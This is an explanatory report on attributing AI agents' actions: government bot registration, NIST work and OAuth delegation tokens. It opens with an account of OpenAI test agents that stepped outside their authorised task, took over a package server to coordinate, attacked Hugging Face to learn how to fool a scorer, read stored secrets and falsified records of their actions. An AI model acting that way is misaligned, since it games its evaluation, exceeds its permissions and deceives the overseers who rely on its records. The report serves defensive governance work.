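Hugging Face initially inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked and how to fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's report, published on the same day as METR's, still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

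METR's account is better supported because the agents' written reasoning contains their plans, while their actions fit both explanations. An agent's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acts, but here hundreds of agents were discussing the same plan with one another. Actions can also indicate intention. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agents sent every destructive command to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. He took this as a sign that they were not trying to break things.

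The test instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in one target program, so nobody had authorised anything else the agents did. On the message board, however, agents gave one another assignments. METR found that nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that originated with a single organiser. Although this resembles delegation, the organiser had no authority to pass on, and an investigator tracing the assignments back would get no further than an agent.

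The chain leads to a person only through the test, which somebody at OpenAI launched for a different purpose. OpenAI has accepted responsibility as a company, and its report does not name whoever was in charge of the run. It is debatable whether OpenAI should name that person publicly, since other people were involved in the decision not to stop the test in June. But a responder inside the company would need the name immediately.

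### Locking down the weights

After the match, OpenAI tried to shut down the research model, which required finding every checkpoint (a version of the model's weights saved at some stage of training). By 23 July, staff had reported that all jobs using that family of models had stopped and that the weights were locked down. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found another checkpoint from the family, which had been receiving little traffic, and shut that down too.

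OpenAI says it moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. It told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers could no longer access the model. The measures did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers continued to use.

The late discovery suggests that on 23 July OpenAI either lacked a complete list of checkpoints or had a list that did not show which ones were running. The reference to low traffic hints that staff were searching by activity, which finds the busiest copies first and misses idle files entirely. An idle copy poses little immediate danger from the agents because nobody is running it, but a thief could use it as easily as a busy one. New encryption keys protect only the copies that staff know about.

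OpenAI needed to start from a reliable count of its checkpoints, as the NSA did with its privileged users. That count has to begin when a job writes the checkpoint file. An entry made then could record the model the checkpoint came from, the file's location and the person who asked for it. When OpenAI extended its shutdown to derived models on 25 July, a record of each model's parent would have produced the list of models covered.

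Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has said that the agents reached any model weights, but neither has denied it. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products, a statement that does not cover unreleased models. Agents gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's computing clusters and read the 956 stored secrets. The weights may still have been out of reach, because a sandbox only has to run an agent's commands and the model itself can be on other machines. OpenAI has not said where its weights were in relation to the cluster, and METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the compromise.

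Hugging Face stores other developers' models, so the same question arises there. Its July disclosure reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, but that finding doesn't cover copying. According to the company's later report, as described in Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to ExploitGym challenges in five datasets. If that account is complete, the agents did not read customers' private models.

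### What OpenAI plans to change

Much of OpenAI's plan concerns containment. The company has removed the package server from its research sandboxes, restricted their network connections and required stronger isolation for risky jobs. It is also training its models to stay within their instructions. The changes to identity and logging are less extensive.

OpenAI is introducing a minimum standard of monitoring across its research systems, including identity and access management, which grants accounts and rights. It is also installing more sensors on individual machines to detect programs that gain higher rights. These measures would make new administrator accounts easier to notice. They would help less with a shared credential, because an agent that uses it as intended creates no new account and gains no rights.

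Monitoring the agents' reasoning will probably help more with attribution. OpenAI intends to extend it to every job where a model has tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Each transcript belongs to one run, so an alert from this system already identifies the agent, unlike an alert from a shared server. The method depends on agents continuing to write their plans in their reasoning. In July they did so openly, even while falsifying records of their actions.

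The plan also addresses the decision of 27 June. Unauthorised coordination between agents will be a reason to escalate an incident, and OpenAI will specify who may pause or end a test. Staff should pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. Under that rule, the staff on duty in June would have had to justify letting the run continue.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the remedy predates AI agents. Once inside, the agents relied mostly on exposed service credentials, so companies should limit each credential's rights, make it expire quickly and monitor how machines use it. OpenAI endorses least privilege and strong authentication in general terms. Its plan does not mention a separate credential or token for each agent, although OpenAI withdrew the shared one in July.

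OpenAI is also building a tool that can stop tests by type of job, type of agent or task. Had it existed on 27 June, responders could have used it to halt every ExploitGym agent at once, but it would not have identified which of those agents had taken over the package server the day before.

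## Government rules for registering bots and AI agents

The agents on OpenAI's package server created administrator accounts that no one had requested or was responsible for. US government agencies try to avoid such accounts by registering software much as they register staff. They give each program an identity and record the name of an employee who is responsible for it. The agencies started with servers and office bots, years before AI agents became common.

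### Identities for software before AI agents

Defense Department policy divides the holders of digital identities into people and non-person entities. Non-person entities include organisations, hardware devices, software applications and information artifacts, according to the Federal CISO Council and GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021). The department issues certificates to servers and network devices, and each certificate ties a name to a cryptographic key. A server proves its identity by showing that it holds the key.

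Unattended bots need the same arrangement. An attended bot fills in forms or moves figures on an employee's computer while she is logged on with her smart card, so it acts in her name. An unattended bot may run on a server at night, when nobody is there to insert a card and type a PIN. If the bot has its own certificate, it can log on and its actions are recorded under its own name. The federal government's common certificate policy requires each device to have a human sponsor who answers for its certificate. A new sponsor must review whether the devices he takes over should keep their certificates.

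NIST's control IA-9 covers programs more generally. An organisation must uniquely identify and authenticate the services and applications it selects before they communicate with users, devices or other services. The control does not mention the person for whom a service acts. Mara Lind's laboratory could comply fully and still lose her name, because the scheduler did authenticate agent-runner. IA-9 is also not in NIST's three standard baselines, the sets of controls that federal systems start from, so it applies only where an agency adds it.

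### Scoring a bot

The playbook is the fullest federal guide to registering a bot. The General Services Administration (GSA) wrote it with a committee of federal security officers and last revised it in December 2022. It is advice rather than policy, but it builds on a 2019 White House memorandum that requires agencies to keep the identities of automated technologies "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". Many agencies were running bots on service or group accounts, which made the bots hard to distinguish from other software.

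An agency first scores the harm a bot could do. In an invented example, a federal laboratory wants a bot, Transfer DW07, to work out each night which model files the next day's tests need and copy them from cluster A to cluster B.

| Factor | Possible scores | Transfer DW07 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 0–10 | Unattended: 10 |
| Most sensitive data | 0–90 | Model weights: 5 or 90 |
| Networks | 0–10 | Internal only: 5 |
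| Effect of its output | 5–90 | Internal and not critical: 5 |
| Account privileges | 0–40 | Standard account: 10 |
| Acting on its own conclusions | 0–10 | No human review: 10 |
| **Total** | | **45 or 130** |

A total of up to 35 is low impact, 36 to 55 is moderate, 56 to 90 is high and anything above 90 is critical. Transfer DW07 is either moderate or critical, depending on how its data is scored. Small volumes of operational data, including intellectual property, score 5, while critical data or very high volumes score 90. These categories weren't written with model weights in mind, but agencies must use the highest score that applies, so a terabyte of weights would probably score 90.

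Autonomy adds little to a bot's score. A bot that acts without human review scores only 10 points more than one that takes no action on its conclusions. This made sense for software that followed a fixed procedure. GSA expected its checks to confirm that a bot "will only act as programmed", but nobody can confirm that about an AI agent that chooses its own steps.

Low-impact bots may not need an identity. In an example from the Federal CISO Council and GSA, a bot that collects public COVID-19 data scores exactly 35 and does not need one. The exemption saves work, but the score reflects the bot's expected use, which may differ from its actual use. For example, OpenAI's shared credential for fetching software packages looked harmless, but agents used it to leave messages.

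### From registration to retirement

Suppose the laboratory rates the bot Transfer DW07 as critical. The test team documents why it needs the bot, and on 2 March the chief information officer, Owen Pratt, signs an acknowledgement that he is the bot's sponsor. The sponsor must be a federal employee and is responsible for the bot's compliance and for overseeing who has access to it.

Pratt appoints a contractor, Lena Sorge, as the bot's custodian. Sorge changes its password, maintains its access and monitors the data going in and out. She must have about as much access as the bot does, so registering the bot also means trusting another person with the weights. Before the bot starts work, the laboratory checks that it has only the rights it needs, that its role leaves no one in control of a whole sensitive process, and that reviewers have examined its code, ethics and possible bias.

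The laboratory then creates the account. If the directory requires a first and last name, the laboratory enters "Transfer" and "DW07". The record lists the sponsor and custodian, the dates they last accepted responsibility, the impact level, the review dates and the network addresses from which the bot may operate. A description of what the bot does is optional, although an investigator would need one to recognise an unusual copy.

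Pratt and Sorge renew their acknowledgements on 2 September, because renewal is required every six months for critical bots and once a year for moderate and high-impact bots. Any change to a critical bot's code requires another code review. The playbook does not specify whether a new underlying model or an edited prompt counts as a code change, though for an AI agent either could matter more than a change to the code.

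On 30 November the laboratory closes cluster A and no longer needs the bot. The playbook has no retirement step and no field for an end date, so the laboratory must use its ordinary rules for closing accounts. Sorge reports that the bot has finished, and an administrator disables the account and revokes its credentials. The laboratory should keep the bot's record, since the logs will contain the name DW07 for years.

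Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends, as a safer default, that temporary agents expire automatically and that access for long-lived ones be justified regularly. A forgotten bot would then lose its access.

### When the sponsor leaves

Suppose Pratt leaves the laboratory on 16 March, two weeks after signing, and nobody updates the record. On 10 June, Transfer DW07 copies a set of weights that no test needed.

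| Question for the investigator | What the record establishes |
|---|---|
| Which account made the copy? | DW07, as before |
| Who accepted responsibility for the bot? | Pratt, on 2 March |
| Who manages it from day to day? | Sorge, if she is still there |
| Who is responsible for it on 10 June? | Nobody the laboratory can hold to it |
| Does anyone still want the bot to run? | Unknown; somebody wanted it in March |

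Pratt's departure removes the person who could say whether the bot's copy served a purpose and who had the authority to order changes. It does not weaken the evidence that the bot made the copy. The next acknowledgement is due on 2 September, 170 days after he left. For a moderate bot, the gap could last 351 days. When an acknowledgement falls due, somebody still has to notice the missing signature, and the playbook does not require the agency to suspend the bot.

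Replacing a sponsor can also cause an error, because the record has only one field for the sponsor and one for the date of the last acknowledgement. If the new sponsor signs on 20 September and the laboratory overwrites both fields, an investigator can see that she accepted responsibility after the June copy, but not who was responsible before her. Keeping each sponsor's name with start and end dates would fix this.

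The custodian's departure would be worse for attribution. Sorge handles the bot's credentials, so if she left and nobody replaced them, a later log entry for DW07 could be her work. The usual procedure for leavers may miss both problems, because it closes the person's accounts and Transfer DW07 has its own. Before the leaver's last day, the laboratory would have to search the register for her name and reassign or suspend every bot that lists it.

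Another option is to name a role instead of a person. In a reader's comment on NIST's blog, the software company Atsign describes naming each agent under "the person or role it works for". A role such as "chief information officer" remains after Pratt leaves, but it may be vacant. An investigator also needs staff records to find out who held it on 10 June.

### What NIST has proposed and what is final

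NIST's work on AI agents could eventually fill some of these gaps, but most of it is still at the proposal stage.

| Work | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Control overlays for AI systems | From August 2025 | Proposed |
| Concept paper on agent identity | February 2026 | Initial public draft |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Programme to develop voluntary guidelines |
| Guidelines on protecting tokens | September 2026 | Final |
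| Ten design tenets | October 2026 | Blog post |
| Practice guide on agent identity | No date | Planned |

An overlay adapts the NIST control catalogue to a particular kind of system. Two of the five overlays NIST proposed in 2025 are for agents, one for single agents and one for groups of agents working together. They could make IA-9 an expected control for agents, which no baseline does now.

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a demonstration in which NCCoE would build example systems from commercial products. The demonstration would link each agent's actions to the agent's own identity, and link agents to specific users so that somebody remains accountable. It would also look at SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and revoking identities across many systems, which could help with retiring agents. The project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves agents from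 untrusted outside sources for later. Its rules would therefore have been more useful to OpenAI, whose own agents misbehaved, than to Hugging Face. In September NCCoE outlined a demonstration in software development, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched on 17 February, is broader and promotes industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* expects NIST to coordinate voluntary guidelines instead of imposing rules, so the article's claim that the launch makes agent risk a compliance obligation is premature. Auditors and customers may still come to demand compliance with the guidelines.

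On 15 September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. These narrow guidelines address stolen and forged tokens, but a sound token does not determine who should sponsor an agent.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for agent identity. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only minimal, temporary access. Its actions should be logged in a record it cannot alter. NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles. The project will end with a practice guide containing worked examples.

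### What commenters disputed

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The main disagreement is over whether existing identity systems can handle agents. NIST's August blog post, which draws on the responses, concludes that established standards are the right foundation. Aegis Labs (2026) argues instead that agents are neither people nor service accounts and need their own authorisation model. The OpenID Foundation (2026), answering a separate NIST request about agent security, takes a middle position. Its members, who work with identity standards every day, warn that users and agents expect more detailed results than today's systems deliver.

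Others objected to the scope. astral100 (2026), in a comment on the concept paper, supports the focus on organisations but asks NIST to add decentralised identifiers, which would let agents prove who they are on open networks without a central registry. In *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), The Box Commons argues that identity is incomplete without evidence of safe behaviour, and wants agents to pass a safety certification before they may act in sensitive settings. Identity is indeed not enough, because a correctly registered agent can still copy the wrong file. But certification would test the agent before it starts work, and its behaviour depends partly on what it reads afterwards.

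Several readers of NIST's blog also pointed out that an organisation authorises an agent at the start of a task, but the agent may later change tools or hand work to another agent. Every permission can be valid even though nobody approved the result. Some of these readers sell products that claim to solve the problem, which is a reason to be more sceptical of their solutions than of their account of the problem.

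### What counts as one agent

Before an organisation can register an agent, it has to decide what the entry refers to. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Depending on what an entry refers to, the agents on OpenAI's message board in July could count as two models, one test or about 1,200 running copies.

| Unit registered | What the entry helps with | What it cannot show |
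|---|---|---|
| Model | Finding every system that uses faulty weights | Which copy acted, or for whom |
| Deployment: a model with its instructions, tools and accounts | Naming a sponsor and a purpose | Which of its running copies acted |
| Running instance | Telling one copy from another | Why anyone started it |
| Task | Comparing actions with a purpose | Which agent acted, if several share the task |

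GSA's digital worker is closest to a deployment. This unit is practical for a sponsor, who can review one entry twice a year but could not sign for each of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI's July tests launched. A running instance is a better unit for a log. An organisation can use both units if a person approves the deployment and software then gives each instance an identifier that refers to the deployment and the task. Lind's laboratory already had such identifiers but did not connect them.

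Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat the question as a legal problem in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection and calls in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI asks who broke into a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company accepts that its agent approved the connection. The original and its copies might count as one agent or as 18.

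The paper distinguishes thin identity, which ties an action to a human principal, from thick identity, which separates agents into lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identity is enough to find a responsible person. The paper argues that the law will also need thick identity, because owners cannot control everything their agents do, and a penalty can deter an agent only if it falls on the right one. Agents must also keep their goals long enough to respond to penalties, so penalties would do little to deter an agent that runs for ten minutes and disappears.

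They propose the A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold property and act through a digital certificate, and every certified action would be legally traceable to the owners. Since agents need money and computing power, those running an A-corp would have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Over time, badly run A-corps would lose their resources, and those that remained would each behave like a single agent.

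The scheme works best for actions that need legal recognition, such as signing a contract. Copying a file doesn't need legal recognition, so an agent trying to steal weights would have no reason to present the certificate unless the storage system required it. Even then, the certificate would identify the A-corp but not which of its agents made the copy. Arbel and colleagues accept that a badly chosen manager could break the law and leave the A-corp to take the blame.

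*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) uses a much broader unit, the non-human identity, which it defines as any digital identity without a human user. This includes agents, service accounts, devices and API tokens, so one agent with a service account and two tokens could count as four identities. This helps explain the paper's figure of more than 80 machine identities for every human one. The figure is a reasonable measure of how many credentials an organisation must protect, but not of how many agents it runs.

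The breadth also weakens one of their examples. They attribute the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which cost billions of dollars, to "a single ungoverned automated agent". The cause was a faulty update from CrowdStrike, which quickly acknowledged it, so a better register would not have made the responsible party any clearer. Their point about delegation is stronger. When one agent passes work to another, organisations rarely specify who is accountable for the second agent's actions, and registering a sponsor for the first agent does not settle that question.

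### Whether the sponsor is really responsible

Naming a bot's sponsor in a register has some value by itself, because an investigator then knows whom to call. The sponsor is responsible in a stronger sense only if they have accepted the role, know roughly what the bot does, can stop it, and face consequences for neglecting it.

Under GSA's process, the sponsor accepts responsibility for the bot by signing an acknowledgement, but learns what the bot is doing mostly through the custodian. The sponsor's listed duties do not explicitly include the power to switch the bot off, and the playbook sets no penalty for neglect. Its checks on the sponsor can also depend on the sponsor. In the Federal CISO Council and GSA's example of a hospital bot that diagnoses patients, the sponsor confirms that the reviews took place. The sponsor and custodian also renew their own acknowledgements and set their own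 reminders, and nobody independent checks whether they still know what the bot is doing.

A long register is also hard to review. At 80 machine identities per person, an organisation with 1,000 employees has 80,000. If 50 managers sponsor them all, each has 1,600, and reviewing each one for five minutes twice a year would take a manager 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Most managers would sign off entries in bulk. Registering deployments instead of credentials and deleting unneeded entries would shorten the list.

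Many organisations could not give a sponsor the power to stop an agent. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites a finding by the software vendor Kiteworks that 60% of organisations cannot quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Vendors have an interest in such numbers, but after the July intrusion OpenAI also had to specify who may pause or end a test.

An organisation can check its own sponsors with little effort by picking ten entries at random, asking each sponsor without warning what the bot did the day before, and having them suspend it for a minute. A sponsor who has left, doesn't recognise the bot or can't suspend it isn't overseeing it, even if the register lists them as responsible.

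Even when a sponsor is diligent, someone else may be to blame for a particular action. Pratt would sponsor Transfer DW07 for as long as it was in use, but a researcher like Lind might start the run that copied the weights. NIST's tenets trace an agent to the person who launched it, while GSA's record names the person who agreed to oversee it. An investigator needs both names, but the register can hold only the sponsor's because each run may have a different launcher.

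## Credentials that name both the person and the agent

A credential that a server issues during a run can name both the agent and the person who launched it, which a register of sponsors cannot do. If each service logs both names, an investigator who finds the agent in a log also finds the person it was working for.

### Impersonation and delegation

The easiest way to let an agent work for a researcher is to give it her access token or her logged-on session. The agent then has her rights, and its actions are logged under her name. According to South, services often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they log the user's own. An agent chooses some of its steps, unlike Edward Snowden's download software, and a log with one name doesn't show which ones.

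This arrangement is called impersonation. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish it from delegation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in January 2020. Under impersonation, a program receives a user's rights in some defined context, and the services it calls there cannot distinguish it from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the services can identify it as acting for the user. Impersonation can be limited to one service or one use, so the two arrangements may allow the same actions, but they differ in what the services can log.

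South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, but some agents operate a browser or desktop by clicking, as a person would. They bypass the programming interfaces where a service could require a token that names both the user and the agent, and the service can hardly distinguish their clicks from the user's. A laboratory that wants both names in its storage log therefore has to keep agents from reaching the weights through pages meant for people.

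### A token exchange, step by step

RFC 8693 extends OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without their password. The program gets a token from an authorisation server and presents it to the service. In this example the token is a JSON Web Token, a short list of fields, called claims, that the server signs digitally. The service can use the signature to check that the server issued the token and that nobody has changed it since.

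Suppose that Mara Lind's laboratory sets up such a server and withdraws agent-runner, the account that all its agents shared. The agent preparing her test now gets access to the job scheduler as follows:

1. Lind gives the agent its instruction at 09:14:03. The agent platform obtains a token with mlind as its subject. An optional "may_act" claim in this token states that agent-5531 may act for her.
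2. The agent has a token of its own, with agent-5531 as the subject.
3. At 09:15:27 the platform sends both tokens to the authorisation server, Lind's as the "subject token" and the agent's as the "actor token". It also specifies the audience, which is the service the agent wants to use, and the scope, which is the set of rights it wants there.
4. The server checks that both tokens are valid, that the "may_act" claim covers this agent, and that the laboratory's policy allows the request. It can refuse, or grant a narrower scope.
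5. The server issues a new token that names Lind and the agent, and the platform presents it to the scheduler.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "jti":   "tk-7f3a",
  "sub":   "mlind",
  "act":   { "sub": "agent-5531" },
  "scope": "submit-test-job",
  "aud":   "job-scheduler",
  "exp":   1791192027
}
```

The "sub" claim is the subject, Lind, and the "act" claim is the actor, her agent. The agent may submit a test job and do nothing else, and only the job scheduler should accept the token. The expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970, is 09:20:27 on 5 October 2026, five minutes after the server issued the token. The first claim is a serial number for the token itself. The scheduler can now write this entry:

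```
09:15:28  job-scheduler  job 88213 accepted
          subject=mlind  actor=agent-5531  token=tk-7f3a
```

The original entry named only agent-runner. The improvement depends on the scheduler copying the token's claims into its log, because a service can check a token without recording who it names. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, sets out the minimum contents of an audit record, including the agent, the user or system it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time, and an identifier that connects the entries for one request. An entry that named only a service account would satisfy NIST's control AU-3, but it would not meet the draft's minimum if the account was acting for a user. The draft also recommends logging a token's identifier or a hash of the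 token instead of the whole token, which a thief could copy from the log and use.

A server can follow RFC 8693 without issuing delegation tokens. The actor token is optional, and if the platform leaves it out, the server can only issue an impersonation token, which names Lind alone. Even when the server receives both tokens, its policy determines whether the new token names both parties. An auditor should therefore check the tokens that the server actually issues.

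An exchange also does not link the new token to the old ones. If the laboratory cancels Lind's original token at 09:16, the agent's token may keep working until it expires at 09:20:27, unless someone has built a way to pass on the cancellation. South calls revocation "a critical, and largely unsolved, problem" and points to protocols that would let an identity provider broadcast such changes almost immediately. Until services support those protocols, the main protection is to give tokens a short lifetime.

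### A chain of two agents

Suppose that job 88213 runs a second agent, transfer-88213, which works out which files the test needs and copies them. It needs a token for the storage service. The scheduler sends the authorisation server the token it received from the first agent, together with the second agent's own token, and the server nests one actor inside the other:

```
{
  "jti":   "tk-81c0",
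  "sub":   "mlind",
  "act":   { "sub": "transfer-88213",
             "act": { "sub": "agent-5531" } },
  "scope": "copy-model-m-from-a-to-b",
  "aud":   "storage",
  "exp":   1791192060
}
```

The outermost actor, transfer-88213, is the current one, and earlier actors are nested more deeply. When deciding whether to allow the copy, the storage service may use the top-level claims, including Lind's name and the scope, and the identity of the current actor. Jones and colleagues make earlier actors, such as agent-5531, "informational only", so they can appear in the log but must not affect the decision.

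The rule may exist because only the current actor holds the token. If earlier actors counted, a weakly protected program might gain access just because a trusted one had come before it. But the rule also prevents the storage service from refusing a copy because an untrusted agent started the chain. The laboratory has to apply that restriction at the authorisation server, which can refuse agent-5531 a token while it is still the current actor.

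South goes further and argues that the service at the end of a chain must be able to cryptographically verify the whole path back to the user. In the example above, the storage service verifies one signature and trusts the authorisation server for the rest. That is reasonable inside one laboratory, where every service already relies on the same server, but less reassuring when the agents belong to different organisations with different servers.

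The rights should also shrink at each step, which South calls scope attenuation. With token exchange, a central server narrows them, so the laboratory keeps control, but every step requires a request to the server. Newer token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let an agent create a more restricted version of its token without contacting anyone. This suits large networks of agents but makes it harder to withdraw a token that several agents have passed on.

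An expiry time is a poor limit on the amount copied. The storage token expires at 09:21:00, but the transfer runs from 09:16:02 to 09:29:22. A service that checks the token only when the copy begins will let it finish, while one that checks it for every file will require a new token partway through. South suggests limiting the number of operations instead. A token valid for one copy of one model would be more useful here than one that lasts five minutes.

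### Proving which program is running

The laboratory can use workload identity to obtain the agent's own token, which the platform sends to the authorisation server in the third step. A workload is a running program, and Kasselman and colleagues treat AI agents as one kind of workload. Workload identity relies on evidence about the environment in which the program runs, so the laboratory doesn't have to store a password or API key with the program. Anyone who copied such a secret could pose as the agent.

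SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely used example. When an agent starts, a provisioning service gathers information from the machine and the platform, such as where the agent is running and how it was deployed. If this information satisfies the laboratory's policy, the service issues a certificate that ties the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key. The agent then proves to other services that it holds the key. The certificate soon expires, and the provisioning service can repeat its checks before replacing it.

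With such a certificate for each test run, OpenAI's package server could have logged which run wrote each note on the message board.

But the certificate identifies a program by its surroundings. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE establishes which machine or container (a packaged program with the files it needs) is running, but not which model weights. Someone could therefore replace the model behind an agent without changing the certificate. A laboratory can also check the software's integrity, but this may not cover the model, because an agent often sends its questions to a model on another machine.

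The certificate also has no place for the name of the person who started the agent. If Lind and a colleague both start the test-preparation agent, the two runs may receive the same identifier, depending on how the laboratory sets up the service. Separate identifiers would distinguish the runs, but an investigator would still have to look up who started each one. SPIFFE does not provide for delegation, so the laboratory can use the certificate to authenticate the agent and the token exchange to add Lind's name.

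The arrangement works best within one organisation, because an outside company has no control over the machines that the evidence depends on. South therefore considers SPIFFE insufficient for agents that work across companies.

### What the IETF has agreed

RFC 8693 is a Proposed Standard, which means the IETF has formally approved it. The IETF's work on AI agents is less advanced. Kasselman and colleagues published the third revision of their draft on 6 July 2026. They describe how to combine OAuth, SPIFFE and related standards, and propose no new protocols. According to the draft's status page, a working group on workload identity (WIMSE) had adopted the draft by 9 September and replaced it with one of its own. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the subject, not that it has approved the text.

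The same group's draft on workload credentials, which defines the formats for certificates and tokens, is nearer completion. Minutes from an IETF meeting in July record that it was in last call, the group's final round of comments, and that its authors hoped to finish before the next meeting, in San Francisco. According to slides for another IETF session that month, on protocols for communication between agents, agent identity was left to WIMSE.

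The drafts still differ on where to put the agent's name. RFC 8693 uses the "act" claim. Kasselman and colleagues use "client_id", the claim that identifies the software requesting access, and keep the user in "sub". In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal, McGuinness (2026) objects that existing standards represent delegated actors inconsistently across token types. The editor's copy uses separate claims for the registration of the software, the person who grants the authority and the actor that uses it.

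If thirty agents run under one software registration, "client_id" may be identical for all of them, in which case the log can't show which one acted, as with agent-runner. Kasselman and colleagues require a unique identifier for every agent to prevent this, but that works only if the laboratory counts each running copy as an agent. Investigators also need to know which field a service uses to record the agent, since a search of "act" would miss agents recorded under "client_id".

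### The copied weights with both measures in place

The table shows the identity recorded in each of the five logs in Lind's example, first as they were originally, then with workload identity alone, and then with tokens that name both the person and the agent.

| Log | Originally | With workload identity alone | With delegated tokens as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Lind's badge | No change | No change |
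| Workstation | mlind | No change | No change |
| Agent | mlind, session 5531 | Adds a verified program | No further change |
| Job scheduler | agent-runner | agent-5531 | **mlind**, through agent-5531 |
| Storage | svc-storage | transfer-88213 | **mlind**, through transfer-88213 and agent-5531 |

The scheduler's and the storage service's logs now include Lind's name. Together they hold three of the seven original entries, including both entries for the copy. From workload identity alone, an investigator could have learned which programs were involved, but not on whose behalf they ran.

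The tokens also let the storage service check Lind's rights. Originally it relied on the rights of svc-storage and never checked hers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes this as the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for a requester who may lack it. With mlind in the token, the service can refuse the copy if she isn't on the model team. But the laboratory must now decide which researchers may have weights copied for them. It could let Lind order a copy between clusters without letting her read the files.

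The token is designed for an agent that works for one person. If Lind and two colleagues direct the same agent in a shared chat channel, the subject claim can name only one of them. South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents, and that these agents could also show everyone in the channel information that only one member is allowed to see. Until a protocol supports them, the laboratory could start a separate run for each request, so that each token names the person who made the request.

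### When the record has both names but is still wrong

Someone who steals the authorisation server's signing key can produce valid tokens in the name of any person and any agent. South's expectation that logs built on delegated credentials will record "unambiguously" who authorised an action and which agent performed it is therefore too strong. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they created administrator credentials that the package server accepted as genuine. If someone used a token forged in Lind's name to make a copy in her laboratory, the storage log would contain a complete and convincing entry for a request she had never made.

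The usual defence is to keep private keys in hardware that signs on request but does not release the key. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this where it is available but do not require it. An intruder who controls the machine may still be able to make the hardware sign, but only until the laboratory regains control. With a copied key, the intruder could keep signing from anywhere until the laboratory replaced it. The server can also keep its own list of the serial numbers of tokens it has issued, on a system the intruder cannot reach. A token in the storage log whose serial number is not on that list is probably a forgery.

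Stealing a single token takes less skill. The tokens in RFC 8693's worked access examples are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief could use Lind's token until it expired. Kasselman and colleagues describe a protection in which the agent signs each request with its private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. They also forbid giving the language model any credentials, because a hidden instruction could make it reveal them. Instead, the surrounding software holds the credentials and makes the calls.

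An intermediate agent can lose part of the chain even if nothing is stolen. If transfer-88213 requests a storage token on its own behalf, as OAuth permits, the log records the second agent but not Lind. If a service exchanges her original token without an actor token, the log records only Lind, as if she had copied the weights by hand. The second error is worse because an investigator who finds Lind's name may stop looking, whereas a missing name is a reason to continue.

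Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, trace the problem to a gap in RFC 8693, which permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or validating them across several exchanges. They propose six sets of rules, some of which disclose only part of the chain to protect privacy. A laboratory would probably want the whole chain for access to model weights. It can already set the storage service to reject any request for weights unless the token names a person and a current actor. The token could still omit an earlier agent, so the authorisation server also has to refuse exchanges that would shorten the chain.

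Human approval is another weak point, because an agent can make requests faster than a person can review them. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds. If Lind had to approve 300 requests, reading each for ten seconds would take her 50 minutes, so she would probably start approving them without reading.

Asking for approval less often would help, as would asking about one specific action. A laboratory could allow routine requests automatically and require approval only for copying weights. The authorisation server would use a protocol called CIBA to send a message to Lind's phone, asking her to approve one copy of model M from cluster A to cluster B. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the server be involved, because clicking "allow" in the agent's own window does not count as authorisation. They also acknowledge that CIBA does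 not fit well when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task.

The approval should then apply only to that copy. Transaction tokens, defined in another IETF draft, are designed for the steps inside a service. Each is valid for a single transaction, and a service should reject it if anyone changes the details, such as the destination. Lind might still approve the message without thinking, but she could not plausibly say later that she had agreed to something else, as she could if she had approved "test preparation" that morning.

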